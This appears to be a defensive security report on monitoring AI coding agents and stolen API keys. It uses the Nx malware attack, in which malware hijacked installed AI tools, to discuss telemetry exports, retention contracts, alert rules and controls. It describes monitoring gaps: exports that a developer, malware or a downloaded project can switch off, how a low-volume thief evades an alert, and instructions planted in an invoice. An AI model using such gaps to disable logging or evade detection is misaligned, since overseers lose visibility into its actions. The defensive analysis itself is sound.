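The evidence was stronger across accounts. If half of the 1,700 victims had an AI tool and most of those had Claude, more than 425 had Claude installed. If 400 of them had a working login, Anthropic would have received nearly identical requests from 400 unrelated customers' accounts within hours, and Claude would have refused almost 100 of them. A monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts, like the stateful monitor in the May 2026 study, might have detected this.

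It might also have dismissed the pattern as the kind of coordination ordinary users produce when, for example, a popular programming tool is updated. The refusals would have been the main difference between the two.

Neither Strumpflohner nor Wiz mentions a warning from an AI provider. Strumpflohner says the maintainers detected the attack because the packages lacked a signature showing where they had been built, and thanks members of the public for alerting them. Even with a perfect monitor, Anthropic could have warned only the victims who used Claude, and only about the part of the attack that involved Claude.

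### The records a company can collect now

Claude Code can send a record of its activity to a system the company controls, using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting this kind of data. Anthropic's documentation calls the exported events the audit source for Claude Code. The export is off until the company sets it up, and even then it leaves out most of the content.

| Event | What the company gets by default | What it can add |
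|---|---|---|
| A prompt | Its length | The text |
| A tool finishes | The tool's type, whether it worked and how long it took | The command, file paths and other inputs |
| A decision to allow a tool | Yes or no, and whether a person, a setting or a script decided | The command in question |
| A refusal by the model | That it happened, and whether the provider assigned a category | The category, such as "cyber" |
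| A connection to an MCP server | Whether it succeeded | The server's name |
| A change in how much the agent may do unasked | The old and new settings | Nothing further |

The refusal event shows a customer something close to what the provider sees. Several "cyber" refusals on an accountant's account would be a good reason to call the accountant, though they would be routine for a security engineer. An identifier also links each prompt to all the actions that followed it, so an investigator can trace a strange command back to the request that caused it.

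The export has gaps. Claude Code doesn't pass its telemetry settings to the programs it starts. If an agent runs a script that contacts fifty machines, the log may show only that command, and the company needs process and network logs to see the rest. When Claude Code runs on a direct API key or through a cloud provider, the events identify an installation and a session but not a person, unless the company adds the user's name.

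Someone could also switch off the export. Administrators can lock where the data goes, but a developer can still disable part of the export unless administrators lock that setting too. Malware running with the developer's permissions could presumably do the same. Even a downloaded code project can disable an unlocked part of the export, though it can't redirect the data to an attacker.

Each product needs its own setup. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes a separate export, on Team and Enterprise plans, for Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office tasks. Claude Code's settings don't apply to Cowork. Agents that a company builds with Anthropic's development kit can use Claude Code's export, because the kit runs Claude Code in the background. These exports don't cover other providers' products, so in the Nx attack, a company that collected only Claude's events would not have seen what Gemini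 or Amazon Q did on its machines.

If the company had not set up an export, it may still find records on the machine. Claude Code stores session transcripts there and deletes them after 30 days by default. A company that learns of an attack two months later will probably have lost them, and malware could delete them sooner.

According to its documentation, Claude Code supplies only the raw events. The customer must analyse them, using its own software to establish what activity is normal, connect sessions and raise alerts.

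### What zero data retention takes away

Under a zero-data-retention contract, a provider can still run live filters but can't compare a request with later ones. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) said that the company's existing safety systems for these customers judged each interaction individually.

The contract also affects what a company can learn after its key is stolen. If a thief used the key for three weeks, a provider that had kept no text could offer the company little more than usage figures and classifier results. The provider would also apply the owner's privacy terms to every request the thief made, so a key from a customer with zero retention may hide an attacker better than an ordinary key.

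Zero-retention contracts have exceptions. Anthropic's applies to its main API and Claude Code, but Anthropic says it doesn't cover the Console, the website where developers manage keys and try out prompts. Anthropic may also keep data where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Claude for Enterprise doesn't include zero retention by default, and Anthropic has to approve and enable it for Claude Code.

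Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models overrides these contracts. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule extended to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. A company can limit the rule's effect by turning on retention only in the workspaces that use these models and keeping its other work on older models.

Anthropic has since made a temporary exception that lets eligible customers use the Fable models without retention for their internal applications. Some products built on Claude may extend the option to their business customers. The live classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception if someone misuses it.

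The exception is meant to last until customers can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the service with customer-controlled storage. Anthropic planned to introduce it in stages from autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had found retention difficult. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group of large financial institutions helped define the requirements, including who holds the data and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

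OpenAI's alternative is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed on August 19, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. According to OpenAI's documentation, customers who combine it with zero retention must provide storage they control, and OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

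Both designs could restore some of the ability to compare requests, which is lost under zero retention. They also put a valuable record in the customer's cloud account. An attacker who had already broken into that account might be able to read or destroy the record, depending on who holds the encryption keys.

### An example: an alert for one key

Unlike its provider, a company knows what each key is for. The following alert rule uses that knowledge. All the figures are invented.

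A company has a program that reads invoices. The program has its own API key and makes 20,000 requests a day, averaging 1,000 tokens each, for a total of 20 million tokens. The daily total usually varies by about 2 million tokens, the standard deviation. The rule has two steps:

1. Raise an alert if the provider's figures show more than 26 million tokens in a day, which is three standard deviations above normal.
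2. Compare the provider's total with the program's own log. If the log accounts for the increase, close the alert. If more than 1 million tokens are missing from the log, call the person responsible for the key.

Suppose a thief uses the key to run a coding agent that makes 300 requests a day. Requests rise by only 1.5%, which nobody would notice. But an agent resends its history with each request, so each one might contain 50,000 tokens. The thief therefore adds 15 million tokens a day, an increase of 75%, and the alert almost certainly goes off on the first day. In the second step, the company would find 20 million tokens in the program's log and 35 million on the provider's bill.

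The count has to include cached tokens, which the provider stores so that it can process repeated text with less computation. Claude Code reports cached tokens separately from "input" tokens, so a rule that counted only "input" tokens could miss most of the history that an agent resends.

A patient thief could still avoid the alert for a while. At 60 requests a day, the thief would add 3 million tokens a day, and the chance of an alert on any given day would be about 7%. Over three weeks, the chance of at least one alert would be 77%, if the days were independent. Lowering the threshold would catch this thief sooner but cause more false alarms.

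If usage followed a bell curve, a key that had not been stolen would exceed the threshold on about one day in 740. A company with 200 such keys would get a false alarm roughly every four days. Real usage is less regular. For example, the number of invoices may double at the end of each month, which would trigger the rule every time. The second step would clear those alerts, because the program's log would show the same increase.

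The second step can also raise false alarms. If the program's logging failed for two hours, about 1.7 million tokens would be missing from its log. A developer who borrowed the key for an experiment would look just like a thief, though the company would probably want to know about that too. If the program's log recorded only token counts, the rule would miss an attacker who worked through the invoice program itself, for instance by planting instructions in an invoice, because the extra tokens would appear in both records.

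### Controls that follow from the cases

**Giving each application its own key makes theft easier to detect.** In the example, the theft stands out because only one program uses the key. If ten similar programs shared a key, their total would be 200 million tokens a day with a standard deviation of about 6.3 million, assuming they varied independently. The threshold would be 19 million tokens above normal, and the thief's 15 million would go unnoticed on about three days in four. A shared key also makes the second step harder, because the company has to collect logs from ten programs before checking for unexplained tokens.

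**Limits on spending and speed.** A limit works even when nobody is looking at the alerts. The victim whose key supplied the reseller Jet Night lost nearly $1 million in under eight hours. If the invoice key stopped working at twice its normal daily spending, a thief could add only about one ordinary day's cost. But the invoice program would stop too, so a thief could shut down the company's own service by using up its limit. A company can reduce this risk by setting a warning level well below the limit. Neither measure helps much against a thief who uses the key lightly to hide their activity.

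**Lists of permitted tools and services.** Administrators can restrict the MCP servers that Claude Code connects to, or turn MCP off. Recent versions can also block requests to any AI service that isn't on the company's list, which would stop an employee from routing Claude Code through a cheap reseller. The Nx attack provides some evidence that restrictions help, since Gemini's default limit on folders blocked almost a quarter of its interactions. A list of permitted MCP servers would not have helped in that attack, because the agents have built-in file search. Malware can also include its own AI client, so the company needs to restrict the machine and its network as well as the approved tool.

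**A named identity for each agent.** Claude Code acts under the identity of the developer who starts it, which is reasonable while the developer is supervising it. An agent that runs every night should have its own account, with access only to what the job requires, so that investigators can separate its actions from a person's. Some products make this separation difficult. For example, when staff use Claude in a shared chat channel through Anthropic's Claude Tag, it acts under one identity for the whole organisation, and Anthropic warns companies in its documentation not to rely on the user fields to identify who made a request.

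**A company can name a contact who can act on a warning.** After the Nx attack, the maintainers left notices on the pages where victims' data had appeared. Wiz says this information wasn't reaching the right people in the victims' organisations. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations, and the vast majority said they hadn't known the attack affected them. More than a day after GitHub removed the leaked data, almost 90% of the GitHub tokens in it still worked.

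An AI provider that finds a stolen key may not be able to warn the company if the only address on the account belongs to a developer who has left. The company should give its providers an address that several people read. At least one of them should have the authority to disable a key at any hour and know what will stop working as a result. Criminals could send false warnings to get a company to hand over a key or shut down a service, so staff should check any warning through the provider's own website.

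Replacing a stolen key may not end the theft. Anthropic describes fake AI services whose operators persuaded people to install programs disguised as tools such as Claude Code. These programs stole the login details on the machine and kept stealing new ones after the victim reset them. A company therefore has to find out how the thief got the key, and clean any infected machine before putting a new key on it.

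### What monitoring costs employees and the company

The records a company uses to detect a hijacked agent also show what its employees do. People ask AI tools about their health, their managers and their plans to quit, sometimes on a work account. If the company stores every prompt, anyone who can search the security logs can read these questions.

By default, Claude Code avoids much of this by leaving out the text of prompts and replies. Anthropic says that current versions of its desktop app do the same for Cowork, and that any content a company chooses to collect from Claude Code goes only to that company's own system.

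Records without any text can still be intrusive. Claude Code can report how long each person spent using it and how many lines of code it added or removed. Those figures are of little use for detecting an attacker, but a manager might use them to rank staff. The company can export the security events without these productivity metrics, and telling employees that it leaves them out would make the monitoring easier to accept.

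Collecting no content would make many investigations impossible. With only the default record of the Nx malware's session, an investigator might see the prompt's length and a series of tool calls, but not its text. A reasonable compromise is to record commands and tool inputs for agents that can reach sensitive systems, and to leave out prompts unless an investigation needs them. Commands can contain passwords and customer data, so few people should have access to this record either, and the company should delete it on a schedule.

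For most of these records, storage costs less than staff time. If 500 developers' agents each made 300 tool calls a day, and each detailed event took up 5 kilobytes, the company would collect 750 megabytes a day, which is cheap to keep. Full copies of 150,000 requests would take up 9 gigabytes a day at Claude Code's default limit of 60 kilobytes each, and many would repeat text from earlier ones.

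People still have to examine the alerts. If each false alarm takes half an hour to clear, one every four days would use about 45 hours of staff time a year, and ten a day would use five hours daily, more than a small company could spare. A small company would do better to start with separate keys, spending limits and a working contact address, which need little daily attention, and add detailed monitoring only for the few agents that could do serious damage.
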